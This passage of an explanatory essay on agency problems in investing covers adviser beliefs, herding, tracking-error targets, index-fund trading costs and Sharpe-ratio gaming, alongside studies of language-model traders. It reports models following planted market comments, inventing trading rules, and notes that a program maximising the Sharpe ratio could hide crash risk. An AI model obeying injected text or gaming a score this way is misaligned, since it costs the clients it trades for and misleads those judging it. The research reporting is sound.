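Matching behaviour in the two accounts suggests that a belief is sincere, but the belief may still come from self-interest. A person who earns a living by selling active funds has a financial incentive to find the arguments for them convincing, and may go on believing them after the pay stops. The behaviour of advisers who left the industry is therefore a good test of whether they were pretending, but not of whether they had persuaded themselves. Cheng and colleagues similarly acknowledge that badly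 designed pay can distort beliefs, and that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware.

In the formula from the first section, the private payoff $B$ would then affect the expectation $\hat{E}$ as well as the choice. Taking commissions away from an experienced adviser would not correct the mistake, though an adviser who had never been paid them might not have made it.

Mistaken beliefs among advisers can also come from selection. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that people who think active management is a waste of money seldom become advisers who sell it. A firm that profits from expensive funds can therefore hire people who believe in them, without asking anyone to lie. Comparing an adviser's own account with a client's would show no dishonesty, but the firm would still gain from the adviser's error.

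The Canadian comparison has another weakness: the advisers earned commissions on their own purchases, so they gained a little from buying the funds. But the commissions didn't make the funds a good investment, because the advisers still underperformed by about 2.5 percent a year with the commissions included.

Neither study covers fund managers. The Canadian advisers recommended funds that other people ran, and the securitisation managers dealt in mortgages. Fund managers may hold mistaken beliefs just as often, but showing this would require data from their personal accounts, since their benchmarks could make them act against their beliefs at work. For advisers at least, the finding affects the choice of remedy. A ban on commissions should stop the pointless switches when sales charges expire, but it would do much less to stop an adviser from sincerely recommending a fund that charges 2.4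 percent a year.

### Errors in advice from language models

A language model has no savings of its own, so researchers can't compare its investments with its clients'. They can instead change the facts in a request and see whether the advice changes as it should.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients who varied independently in age, income, savings, investment horizon and other traits. They asked four of OpenAI's GPT models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products, then fitted simple statistical models to see which facts predicted the portfolios. In most of the GPT models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. Aggressive clients got shares and cautious ones got bonds. A client who needs the money next year should not get nearly the same advice as one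 who needs it in 30 years, so this is a problem even if the ideal portfolio is unknown. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly. Letting the models search the web reduced the dependence on risk tolerance in some cases, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

Other errors concern the products. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models, all now old, for recommendations in thousands of invented situations. Every model had Microsoft among its top three shares by amount invested, and six had Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus put 31.57 percent of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. That is far more than any broad index fund holds, though a preference for big companies isn't a mistake in itself, since index funds also hold more of Apple than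 of most companies. Telling the models to be fair or to think step by step barely reduced the concentration on average.

Zhi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models favour famous companies because those companies appear so often in the training text. They also warn that a developer could one day accept payment for promoting a product. A client would find it hard to tell the difference, since a model biased by its training data may recommend the same funds as a model whose owner is paid to promote them. In the Schwab case, regulators could settle the question because they had the firm's internal analysis.

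### Why managers copy one another

Mistakes do more damage when many people make the same one. Managers often buy and sell the same assets at the same time, which economists call herding. Only some explanations for herding depend on managers' concern for their careers.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's well-known paper *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models two managers who decide one after the other whether to make an investment. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers all receive the same informative signal because they are picking up the same facts, while the others receive noise. Employers later judge each manager by whether the decision turned out right and whether it matched the other manager's.

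Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and that everyone else's is a coin toss. If employers assume that both managers acted on their own signals, they will put the chance that the second manager is able at:

| | Agreed with the first manager | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision was right | 65% | 53% |
| Decision was wrong | 46% | 13% |

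In this model, able managers always agree, so a manager who disagrees with the others looks less able even if he turns out to be right. He looks much worse if he is wrong alone than if the others are wrong too.

If the first manager invests and the second then receives a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and the investment has an even chance of success. If the second manager also invests, employers will on average put the chance that the manager is able at 56 percent. If the second manager declines, the average is 33 percent. Copying is therefore better for the manager's reputation, whatever it does to the client. If success would earn the client $10 million and failure would lose $12 million, the investment was worth making on the first manager's good signal alone. With both signals known, it loses $1 million on average, but the second manager still makes it. Scharfstein and Stein showed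 that copying can persist even when employers expect it and so learn nothing from it.

A manager investing their own money would turn this investment down, so reputational copying should disappear from personal accounts. It therefore poorly explains the securitisation managers' decisions about their own homes, which no employer was evaluating.

Managers can also make the same choice because they share information. If a company announces excellent results, a hundred managers may buy its shares without considering what the others do, and their clients may benefit. Or managers may share an error, for instance because they all learned the same faulty valuation method. Trading records look much the same in all these cases. But an agent with no reputation could still herd because of shared information or a shared error, and better career incentives would not stop it.

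Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work out what happens when such agents share errors. Divide each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between agents, the variance of their average across $N$ agents is

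$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because independent errors cancel out. The second stays the same however many there are.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and estimated $\sigma^2$ at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so averaging any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, which weakens the usual advice to diversify across suppliers. The remaining variance also includes responses to price trends and analysts' opinions, which may be sensible rather than mistaken.

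They then put language models into a simulated market. When the models had a fairly accurate estimate of an asset's value, replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every round included eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error in that version was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The models had no careers to protect, and the same tendency to agree helped or harmed the market depending on whether the shared information was true. Some of the harm may have come from obedience, because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value.

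### A crowd of trading programs

DX Terminal Pro was a 21-day event in February and March 2026 in which 3,505 people each put real cryptocurrency into an account that a language model traded for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), published that September by the laboratory that built the system, describes the results. Users wrote instructions and set five sliders for things such as risk and trade size, but only the models could choose trades. Every few minutes, each model could buy or sell one of 12 tokens or do nothing. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token, called FEET, within an hour. Only 16.2 percent of accounts finished the event in profit.

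None of these traders had a salary or a reputation, so Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism can't have been at work directly. (The models may have learned from human text to trade like people who do have careers.) Several other causes are possible. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the event, reports that the accounts did not communicate, but all used the same Qwen model and prompt template and read the same market data. Each purchase also raised the trading volume and momentum that the next account saw. The laboratory does not single out one cause, and its design gives no way to do so. An experiment could hide recent trades from half of the accounts, or give half of them a different model, and count how many still bought FEET.

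Using the same model is unlikely to be enough on its own. In 92.9 percent of trades, other accounts traded the same token in the opposite direction within the same five-minute window. Barton and colleagues attribute this to differences in users' settings, instructions and existing holdings. The laboratory also replayed recorded situations from a later system to two newer Qwen models and had them pick a trade three times in each situation. The models changed their choice in about 90 to 95 percent of cases.

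Tests before the launch give firmer evidence of shared error because the laboratory could change one thing and measure again. The event periodically eliminated the least valuable token and compensated its holders. The prompt described the falling price before it explained the compensation, and the models placed 4,938 orders in three hours to sell a token facing elimination, although holding it could have paid better. After the laboratory rewrote the prompt to put the compensation first, the affected accounts kept 78.0 percent of their money invested, up from 42.9 percent. In 57 percent of decisions to sell, the models also cited trading rules they had invented. New wording, which told them among other things that their earlier decisions were not precedents, cut this to 3 percent. Neither rewrite changed anyone's pay or the models' score.

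One error does seem to come from the models themselves. The laboratory took real trading situations and swapped the tokens' names, so that any name could appear with any set of market figures. Models from four developers still chose tokens named after animals more often, even when they cited the market data in their explanations.

The other well-known results come from the laboratory's later system, DXAP, which ran from June 2026 and mostly used pretend money at real prices. DXAP showed its models a short list of contracts that included the three with the largest recent gains. The models picked the third-largest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The two would normally be in much the same market position, so Barton and colleagues can reasonably attribute the difference to the display. The models chose largely from the contracts they were shown, so a developer's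 decision about what to display affected where the money went.

DXAP's models also borrowed to enlarge their bets. The median position was 5.0 times the money staked, so a 20 percent move in the wrong direction would wipe out the stake. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by how much the price had been swinging. The median was 5.0 in every group, although the swings were 5.7 times as large in the wildest group as in the calmest. The exchange closed 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest group because the stake was nearly gone, and 4.3 percent in the wildest.

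This apparent failure to understand risk may reflect the users' instructions. Users set the risk slider, and borrowing rose with it. When they named a figure in their instructions, the models largely kept to it. A good human trader with the same instructions would probably have bet less in volatile markets. The record doesn't show whether the models misjudged the danger or treated the setting as an order. In 45 percent of new positions, the model stated how far the price could move before the stake was lost, but it chose the same size of bet regardless. Of those positions, 5.8 percent ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest.

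## Targets set against a benchmark: the obedient manager and the index fund

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still cost the client money if the instructions leave out something the client cares about. An instruction to beat a benchmark usually leaves out the portfolio's total risk. In theory, investors should care how much their whole portfolio swings in value, but clients judge professional managers against a benchmark. According to *On Portfolio Optimization*, managers therefore optimise on tracking error as standard practice. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between their return and the benchmark's. A fund that copies its benchmark exactly has a tracking error of zero, even in a year when both lose 40 percent.

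*Benchmarks as Limits to Arbitrage* (Baker, Bradley and Wurgler, 2011) describes the typical contract between an institution and its manager. The manager should maximise the information ratio (expected return above the benchmark divided by tracking error) without borrowing. Clients have good reasons to want this, since a known benchmark makes skill easier to judge, and a client who employs ten managers can keep track of overall risk if each one stays near an agreed index.

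### What an obedient manager holds

In 1992 the economist Richard Roll worked out which portfolio such a manager would choose. Let $b$ be the benchmark's weights, $\mu$ the expected returns of the available shares, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances. The manager holds $b + x$, where the departures $x$ add up to zero because extra money in one share has to come out of another. To beat the benchmark by $G$ with the least tracking error, the manager solves

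$$\min_x \; x'\Sigma x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x'\mu = G, \quad x'\mathbf{1} = 0$$

Attaching a Lagrange multiplier to each condition gives the solution:

$$x = \frac{G}{d}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \mu_0\mathbf{1}), \qquad d = (\mu - \mu_0\mathbf{1})'\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \mu_0\mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the expected return of the portfolio with the lowest possible variance, and $d$ is larger when the market offers more return for extra risk. The benchmark's weights do not appear in the solution, so managers with the same beliefs and the same $G$ make the same departures from their benchmark whether it is sensible or badly built. Any flaw in the benchmark therefore stays in the portfolio.

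If the benchmark has expected return $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the portfolio's total variance is

$$\sigma_p^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{2G(\mu_b - \mu_0)}{d} + \frac{G^2}{d}$$

The target penalises $G^2/d$, which is the squared tracking error. It ignores $2G(\mu_b - \mu_0)/d$, the extra variance that arises because the departures tend to move with the benchmark. The same term raises the portfolio's beta, its sensitivity to the market. (A portfolio with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain or lose 12 percent when the market moves 10 percent.) With the benchmark standing in for the market,

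$$\beta_p = 1 + \frac{G(\mu_b - \mu_0)}{d\,\sigma_b^2}$$

This is above 1 whenever the benchmark has a higher expected return than the lowest-risk portfolio, as a broad share index normally does.

Suppose the lowest-risk portfolio has an expected return of 6 percent and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 10 percent. The benchmark has 8 and 16 percent, $d$ is 0.04, and the manager has to beat the benchmark by one percentage point:

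| Portfolio | Expected return | Volatility | Tracking error | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Obedient manager | 9.0% | 19.5% | 5.0% | 1.20 |
| The same manager, held to a beta of 1 | 9.0% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 1.00 |
| Best return at the benchmark's volatility | 8.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 0.88 |

The manager earns the extra point by raising volatility from 16.0 to 19.5 percent. Another portfolio would have given the client half a point more than the benchmark with no extra volatility. Its information ratio is 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the manager's choice, so a manager who follows the target will reject it.

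The formulas show that the obedient portfolio's unnecessary variance equals the benchmark's, whatever the size of $G$. So unless the benchmark is efficient, the obedient portfolio is inefficient, meaning that another portfolio offers the same expected return with less total risk.

*Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* recounts Roll's remedy, an additional limit on the portfolio's beta. Fixing beta at 1 eliminates the term that the target ignores, which in the example removes almost all of the unnecessary risk. It also raises tracking error from 5.0 to 8.3 percent, so a manager judged on tracking error has no reason to adopt the limit voluntarily, and the client has to write it into the contract. Jorion's *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (2003) likewise concludes that managers told to beat a benchmark pay no attention to total risk,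 and that their portfolios are seriously inefficient unless the client adds further constraints.

It is less clear how much this costs in practice. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (Alankar, Maymin and colleagues, 2026) simulated portfolios of American shares and bonds from 2004 to 2026 under tracking-error limits ranging from tight to loose. Return per unit of total risk did not differ statistically across the range, although the limits became costly during crises. The loss may therefore be small in most years and hard to detect in a short record.

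This algebra includes no fee, bonus or career concerns. An agent with the same target but no private payoff would hold the same portfolio, so the extra risk remains under the replacement test.

### Why safe bargains look unattractive

The same target affects how a manager judges a single share. Economists often split a share's expected return into the riskless interest rate $R_f$, a reward for market risk, and alpha, which is whatever remains:

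$$E(R) = R_f + \beta\pi + \alpha$$

The market premium $\pi$ is the return that investors expect from the whole market above the riskless rate. If the benchmark is the market, its expected return is $R_f + \pi$, and subtracting this gives

$$E(R) - E(R_m) = \alpha - (1 - \beta)\pi$$

Holding more of the share than the benchmark does therefore raises the manager's expected outperformance only if $\alpha > (1-\beta)\pi$, the condition that Baker and colleagues derive.

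Suppose the riskless rate is 3 percent and the market premium is 5 percent, so the market's expected return is 8 percent. A share with a beta of 0.7 then needs an alpha above 1.5 percent to help the manager beat the benchmark. If its alpha is 1 percent, its expected return is 7.5 percent, half a point below the benchmark. A client with 70 percent of their money in an index fund and 30 percent in cash would bear the same market risk and expect only 6.5 percent. The share is good value for the client, but the manager does better by holding less of it than the index does.

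The reverse happens with risky shares. A share with a beta of 1.3 and an alpha of −1 percent has an expected return of 8.5 percent, which is 0.5 percentage points above the benchmark. A client who wanted that much market risk could have borrowed 30 cents for every dollar of their own, put it all in an index fund, and expected 9.5 percent.

Borrowing would solve the manager's problem too. A manager who borrowed against low-beta shares could raise the portfolio's beta back to 1 and keep the alpha. But few mutual funds borrow, and American law limits how much they can. Baker and colleagues checked the five largest active American share funds in July 2010 and found that none used borrowed money.

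### The low-volatility anomaly and its rival explanations

If many managers avoid low-beta shares for this reason, those shares should be cheap and should later earn more than their risk warrants. Baker and colleagues sorted all American shares each month from 1968 to 2008 by how volatile their prices had been. A dollar kept in the least volatile fifth grew to $59.55, while a dollar kept in the most volatile fifth shrank to 58 cents, even before trading costs. Among the 1,000 largest companies, the figures were $53.81 and $7.35. Economists call this the low-volatility anomaly, because investors normally expect to earn more for taking more risk.

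In the model by Baker and colleagues, some investors delegate to managers with a benchmark and others choose their own shares. When the two groups trade with each other, expected returns become

$$E(R) = R_f + c + \beta(\pi - c)$$

where $c$ is positive and grows with the amount of delegated money. A share with a beta of 0.7 then earns $0.3c$ more than its market risk warrants, and one with a beta of 1.3 earns $0.3c$ less. This happens even if no investor makes a mistake.

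In the model, the reward for risk shrinks, but historically it was negative. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are unlikely to explain the whole anomaly, and their figures support this. The lowest-risk fifth of large companies had a beta of 0.70 and an alpha of 2.0 percent a year. With a market premium of about 4 percent, that was more than the alpha of about 1.2 percent they needed to help a benchmarked manager. But they beat the market by only 0.62 percent a year with a tracking error of 7.45 percent, an information ratio of 0.08. Simple strategies of buying cheap shares or recent winners had ratios of 0.51 and 0.64, so a manager with limited room for tracking error would have done better to use it on those.

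The most volatile large companies trailed the market by 1.29 percent a year, so managers pursuing the target had no reason to favour them as a group. Someone else must have been willing to overpay for them. Baker and colleagues suggest ordinary investors who treat volatile shares like lottery tickets, or who are too confident in their own forecasts. Overconfident optimists can set a share's price if pessimists are reluctant to bet against it. Both explanations trace the overpricing to investors' error.

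Other explanations for the low returns of volatile shares involve neither a benchmark nor a mistake. Fischer Black pointed out in the 1970s that investors who want high returns but cannot borrow may buy high-beta shares instead. Beta and volatility may also be poor measures of risk. But volatile shares did especially badly in the downturns of 1973–74 and 2000–02 and the crashes of 1987 and 2008, so it is hard to argue that investors accepted low returns in exchange for protection. Jason Karceski attributed the low returns to fund clients, who chase returns and so make managers care most about doing well in rising markets.

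The evidence does not separate these causes well. The anomaly grew while institutions' ownership of American shares rose from 30 to 60 percent, and American mutual funds had an average beta of about 1.10, as Roll's result predicts. But when Baker and colleagues tested directly whether the anomaly had grown with benchmarking, the trend was only marginally significant. Bradley managed low-volatility strategies at the investment firm Acadian, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. Benchmarks help explain why professionals did not exploit the anomaly, but there is much less evidence that benchmarks created it.

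### Copying the index without a career to protect

A strong enough penalty for tracking error leads a manager to copy the index. Suppose the score is expected outperformance minus $\gamma$ times the squared tracking error, which is the objective Baker and colleagues give the managers in their model. For one share that the manager expects to beat the rest of the benchmark by $m$, with a relative volatility of $s$, the best departure from the benchmark weight is

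$$w = \frac{m}{2\gamma s^2}$$

Suppose the share makes up 7 percent of the index, its relative volatility is 30 percent, and the manager expects it to lag by one percentage point. If $\gamma$ is 5, the manager cuts the holding by 1.1 percentage points, which still leaves 5.9 percent of the client's money in the share. If $\gamma$ is 50, the holding is 6.9 percent. Someone investing their own money would have little reason to start from 7 percent.

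In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers copy one another to protect their reputations. Here a large $\gamma$ is enough to produce the same behaviour, so a program with no reputation to protect would copy too. Human managers may have both reasons, and we could not tell from their portfolios which mattered more.

Copying the benchmark costs investors more when the fund charges for active management. On $100,000, the average active fund costs $590 a year more than the average index fund. The manager's obedience explains why the portfolio resembles the benchmark, but not the higher fee, which benefits the firm.

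### Index funds that wait for the close

Index funds probably come closest to an experiment in removing the manager's private payoff. Their managers do not choose which shares to own and seldom earn anything extra for beating the index, and their firms charge low fees. But the managers must trade when the index changes, and the way they trade costs their clients money.

Index providers such as S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, usually announce several days ahead which shares will enter and leave an index. The change takes effect at the closing price on a stated date. A fund that buys at that price will match the index, but other traders know in advance that it will buy.

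Li, in *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, studied this with the daily holdings of 732 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Between 2012 and 2020, these funds added or dropped a stock about 122,000 times, and they almost always made the whole trade in one day. Li also calculated what each fund's value would have been if it had traded at the open, during the day or at the close, and closing prices best matched the actual values.

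Among funds that followed public indexes in this way, prices moved against the fund by an average of 67 basis points (0.67 percent) in the five days before the trade and moved back by 20 basis points afterwards. Li puts the 67 basis points at about three times what other institutions pay on trades of similar size. The difference is striking because those institutions may know something about the company, which usually makes trading more expensive, while an index fund only follows a list.

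Shares often join an index after good news, so the run-up alone does not prove that the funds caused it. Li therefore compared these funds with ETFs that follow private indexes, whose changes outsiders can only guess. After adjusting for the size of the trade and the share involved, the run-up was 14 basis points smaller for the private-index funds. The later reversal, measured over 60 days, was also 30 basis points smaller. The typical fund replaces 16 percent of its portfolio a year, and each replacement requires a sale and a purchase, so Li calculates a possible saving of $16\% \times 2 \times 30 = 9.6$ basis points a year. Using the difference in run-ups instead would give about 4.6 basis points.

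The comparison between Vanguard and BlackRock, two of the largest fund companies, is cleaner. Li found 16 pairs of their ETFs that tracked the same indexes. Vanguard does not publish its ETFs' holdings every day, and its funds appear to spread their trades over the days before and after each index change. Vanguard's ETFs beat BlackRock's by 1.8 basis points a quarter, or 7.3 a year, before fees. The gap opened only around index changes and was absent a month later. On $100,000, it is worth $73 a year, more than the $50 that the average index mutual fund charged in 2025.

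### A loss that tracking error does not show

Clients seldom notice this cost, because the index's return includes it too. Suppose a share costs $100 when the index provider announces that the share will join the index, $105 at the close on the day it joins, and $102 a month later. The index counts the share as bought at $105. A fund that pays $105 loses $3 a share and matches the index. A fund that bought early at $101 gains $1 a share but has a tracking error.

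Arnott and Wu (2026), in *The Active Side of Indexing*, trace this arrangement to October 1989. Until then, Standard & Poor's changed the S&P 500 as soon as it announced a change, and index funds had to buy the next day at higher prices. Clients could see the cost as a gap between the fund's return and the index's. Once Standard & Poor's began to announce changes in advance, funds could trade at the price the index used, and the gap nearly disappeared. Arnott and Wu argue that managers now prefer a certain but hidden loss to a visible departure from the index that might drive clients away.

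Their figures show how much prices have moved between the announcement and the change, relative to the market:

| | 1989–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares joining the S&P 500, before the change | +4.99% | +3.7% |
| Shares dropped from it, before the change | −7.23% | −2.1% |
| Shares joining, in the following year | −1.61% | −11.3% |
| Shares dropped, in the following year | +20.43% | −11.9% |

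(The dropped shares exclude companies that left because of events such as a merger.)

It seems too strong to call the whole gap between the new and dropped shares before the change a trading cost, as Arnott and Wu do. A fund that buys after a rise loses only if the price later falls back, and in the earlier period the new shares gave up little of their gain in the following year. In the later period the dropped shares kept falling, so selling them left the funds better off.

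Researchers also disagree about whether the effect still exists. Arnott and Wu cite research by Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, who found that the average jump for shares joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4 percent in the 1990s to 0.3 percent between 2010 and 2020. Arnott and Wu think the effect has since returned, but their recent sample has only 38 additions. One of them, the vaccine maker Moderna, rose 30 percent before it joined, and excluding it lowers the average from 3.7 percent to about 3.0. Arnott also founded Research Affiliates, a firm that designs alternative indexes. The gap between Vanguard's and BlackRock's funds is better evidence that the cost is real, although it is much smaller than the price movements in the S&P 500 might suggest.

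### Trading off tracking error against cost

Tasitsiomi (2025), in *On the hidden costs of passive investing*, models a fund that has ten days to buy a share before it joins the index. A trader who knows this buys some of the shares first and sells them to the fund at the end. Leaving out small trading charges, the price at time $t$ is

$$S_0 + \gamma\,Q(t) + \eta\,v(t)$$

where $Q$ is the number of shares that the fund and the trader have bought so far, $v$ is the number they are buying per day, and $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set how strongly each affects the price. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the penalty for tracking error.) The fund minimises its cost plus a penalty for holding the share before the index does. Without the penalty and the trader, it buys the same number of shares every day. As the penalty grows, it leaves more of the buying to the end.

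In one of Tasitsiomi's cases, the fund needs five million shares at a starting price of $50, and the trader buys half a million of them in advance. If the fund waits until the last day, it pays about $55 a share. If it spreads its purchases evenly, it pays about $50.80 on average and saves around $21 million, or 7.5 percent of the cost. The extra tracking error is only about 3 basis points a year, because the stock makes up 1 percent of the fund and the mismatch lasts ten days.

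The saving applies only to that share, so it amounts to about 7.5 basis points of the whole fund. Halving $\eta$ would roughly halve the saving, and Tasitsiomi chose a plausible value for $\eta$ without estimating it from index changes. Li measured a far smaller average price movement than the one in this example, though most trades in Li's data were also small relative to the market. Tasitsiomi presents the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

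In the model, the trader's profit rises from about $2 million when the fund cares only about cost to about $14 million when the penalty for tracking error is high. A fund that has to buy at a known time, whatever the price, gives the trader a reason to push the price up first.

### Is the index fund merely obedient?

An ETF Stream article on Li's research objects that index fund managers can reduce these costs by spreading their trades over several days, delaying a purchase when too many others are buying, or asking a broker to match them with a seller. David Hsu, a product specialist at Vanguard, told the publication that trading ahead of index funds had declined since the financial crisis.

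The results for Vanguard's own funds support the claim that spreading trades works. But Li found that nearly all the funds with daily published holdings still traded on a single day. A fund that matched with a seller at the closing price would also still pay for any rise that had already happened.

Index fund managers may keep trading this way partly because they put in little effort. They usually gain nothing by beating the index, and the average manager in Li's data ran about seven ETFs. But an agent that did not mind extra work might still trade at the close if it were scored on tracking error, because buying at the closing price gives a perfect score and buying earlier can only worsen it. The single-day trade therefore survives the replacement test under that score, while an agent scored on the client's return would have a reason to spread its purchases.

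Self-interest plays a part in the choice of score. Li cites evidence that funds linked to well-known indexes attract more money, and suggests that clients may take a high tracking error as a sign of poor management. A fund company that earns a percentage of assets can therefore profit from promising tight tracking, even if its clients would earn slightly more with looser tracking. Vanguard's ownership may be relevant, because its investors own the funds and the funds own the company. But one company is not much evidence, and Vanguard also has the skill and size to trade differently.

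But clients may have good reasons to want tight tracking. They can check it easily, and a manager allowed to depart from the index could do so carelessly. Paying 7 basis points a year to avoid that risk might be reasonable, but clients can't make that choice if they see only that the fund matched its index and don't know about the cost.

With private indexes, the firm's self-interest seems to reduce trading costs. Li thinks fund companies create these indexes mainly to avoid paying for a famous one, and that the lower trading costs are a by-product. Funds that followed private indexes also charged more, about 50 basis points a year on average compared with 32 for funds that followed public indexes, so their clients were not necessarily better off.

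### Market exposure that passes for skill

If the market premium is 5 percent a year, a portfolio with a beta of 1.3 and no alpha will beat the market by 1.5 percentage points a year on average. A developer who keeps whichever trading program earns the most in a rising market may therefore select for exposure to the market.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) tested whether language-model traders earn more than this. Six models from four developers traded 56 large American companies in simulations of three periods: a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and recent headlines and could place orders, which the simulation filled at the next day's opening price. The models could not borrow or bet against a share. In some runs, Wang hid the companies' names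 and the dates to limit what the models could remember about those years.

Wang then divided each run's return into alpha and the part that came from exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return, using absolute values for gains and losses.

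A single run's alpha would have to be about 14 percent a year to be distinguishable from luck, so the average over all runs and the individual trades are more informative. Wang compared each trade with the same trade in a random company from the same industry on the same day. Random choices would put a run at the 50th percentile on average, and the models' runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, slightly more than the four or five expected by chance in each group.

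Unlike Roll's obedient manager, the models had betas below 1, because they held much of their money in cash. Roll's result concerns agents with a tracking-error target, and Wang's prompt did not prescribe a trading style, so this does not count against it. The low betas affected how skilful the models looked. When the S&P 500 fell 18.6 percent in 2022, all six lost less, mainly because they owned fewer shares. None of them matched its 12.1 percent gain in 2026. In 2020 Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 percent in the run with names hidden, compared with the index's 17.2, by favouring growth companies.

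The models' ranking by return would have changed from period to period and depended partly on chance. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

The timing of news can also distort the score. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 32.0 basis points a trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, which let the rule trade at the 4 pm close on news from that evening. When it could trade only after publication, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

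These results apply to general-purpose models that made one decision at a time from public information, without tools of their own. None was larger than a mid-size commercial model, and all the shares were in big companies, whose prices react quickly to news. A system with more useful data or a tested strategy might do better.

The models were much better at following instructions about risk than at choosing shares. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or was falling, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and it fell in all six comparisons. None of the rules Wang tried with that model measurably improved its returns. In another test, three models could borrow to invest up to twice their money, and none of them borrowed. The traders on DXAP had borrowed heavily, but there the users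 had set the level of risk.

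## Risk-adjusted scores and hidden tail risk

A tracking-error target leaves out total risk. The natural repair is to divide a fund's return by the risk it took. William Sharpe proposed such a score in 1966 to evaluate mutual funds, and investors still use it widely to rank managers. The Sharpe ratio is

$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the fund's average return, $r_f$ is the riskless interest rate, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns. For the S&P 500 it was 0.45 between 1926 and 2000, according to Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*.

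The Sharpe ratio works well when returns scatter evenly around their average, but badly when a fund has tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a fund earns 6 percent in nine years out of ten and loses 60 percent in the other, with the bad year arriving at random. The average return is $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 60 = -0.6$ percent, so if the interest rate is zero, the client would do better to hold cash. After nine good years and one bad one, $100,000 would become about $67,600. The standard deviation is 19.8 percent and the true Sharpe ratio is −0.03.

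The client sees only the track record, not the true Sharpe ratio. The chance of no crash is 73 percent over three years, the average bonus period in Ma and colleagues' sample, and 59 percent over five. Until there is a crash, every year shows the same 6 percent, so the measured standard deviation is zero and the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite. Real returns are never that smooth, but if the good years varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the measured ratio would still be about 3, more than six times that of the S&P 500.

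### How selling options raises the ratio

A manager can produce this pattern by selling options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, so it works like insurance against a market fall. A call option gives the right to buy, and pays off when the market rises. The seller collects a premium upfront and has to pay if the buyer uses the option. A fund with $100 million could get the returns above by selling crash insurance for $6 million a year and paying out $66 million in the one year in ten when the market crashes. A fair premium would be $6.6 million, so the fund is charging too little, but its returns still look excellent most of the time.

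Selling options can raise the Sharpe ratio even when the investor knows all the probabilities, because the standard deviation counts a very large gain as risk, just like a very large loss. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the coming year. By buying those companies and betting against the rest, the analyst would have earned an average of about 64 percent a year from 1981 to 1999 with no losing years. But the Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 across all industries, and about 2.5 among utilities, because the gains varied in size. The analyst could have improved the ratio by giving up the largest gains, as selling a call does.

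Goetzmann and colleagues then worked out which portfolio has the highest possible ratio. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let $q_i$ be today's price of a claim that pays $1 in that outcome, leaving out interest. For an average return of $\bar{x}$ above the riskless rate, the best portfolio earns

$$x_i = \bar{x} + \frac{\bar{x}}{S_*^2}\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right), \qquad S_*^2 = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i} - 1$$

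where $S_*$ is the highest ratio attainable. The fraction $q_i/p_i$ is the price of insurance against an outcome relative to its probability. Investors pay most, relative to the odds, for protection against a crash, so this portfolio takes its largest losses in a crash. Holding it takes no skill at picking shares. A program trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio, and allowed to trade options, would have reason to hold the same portfolio.

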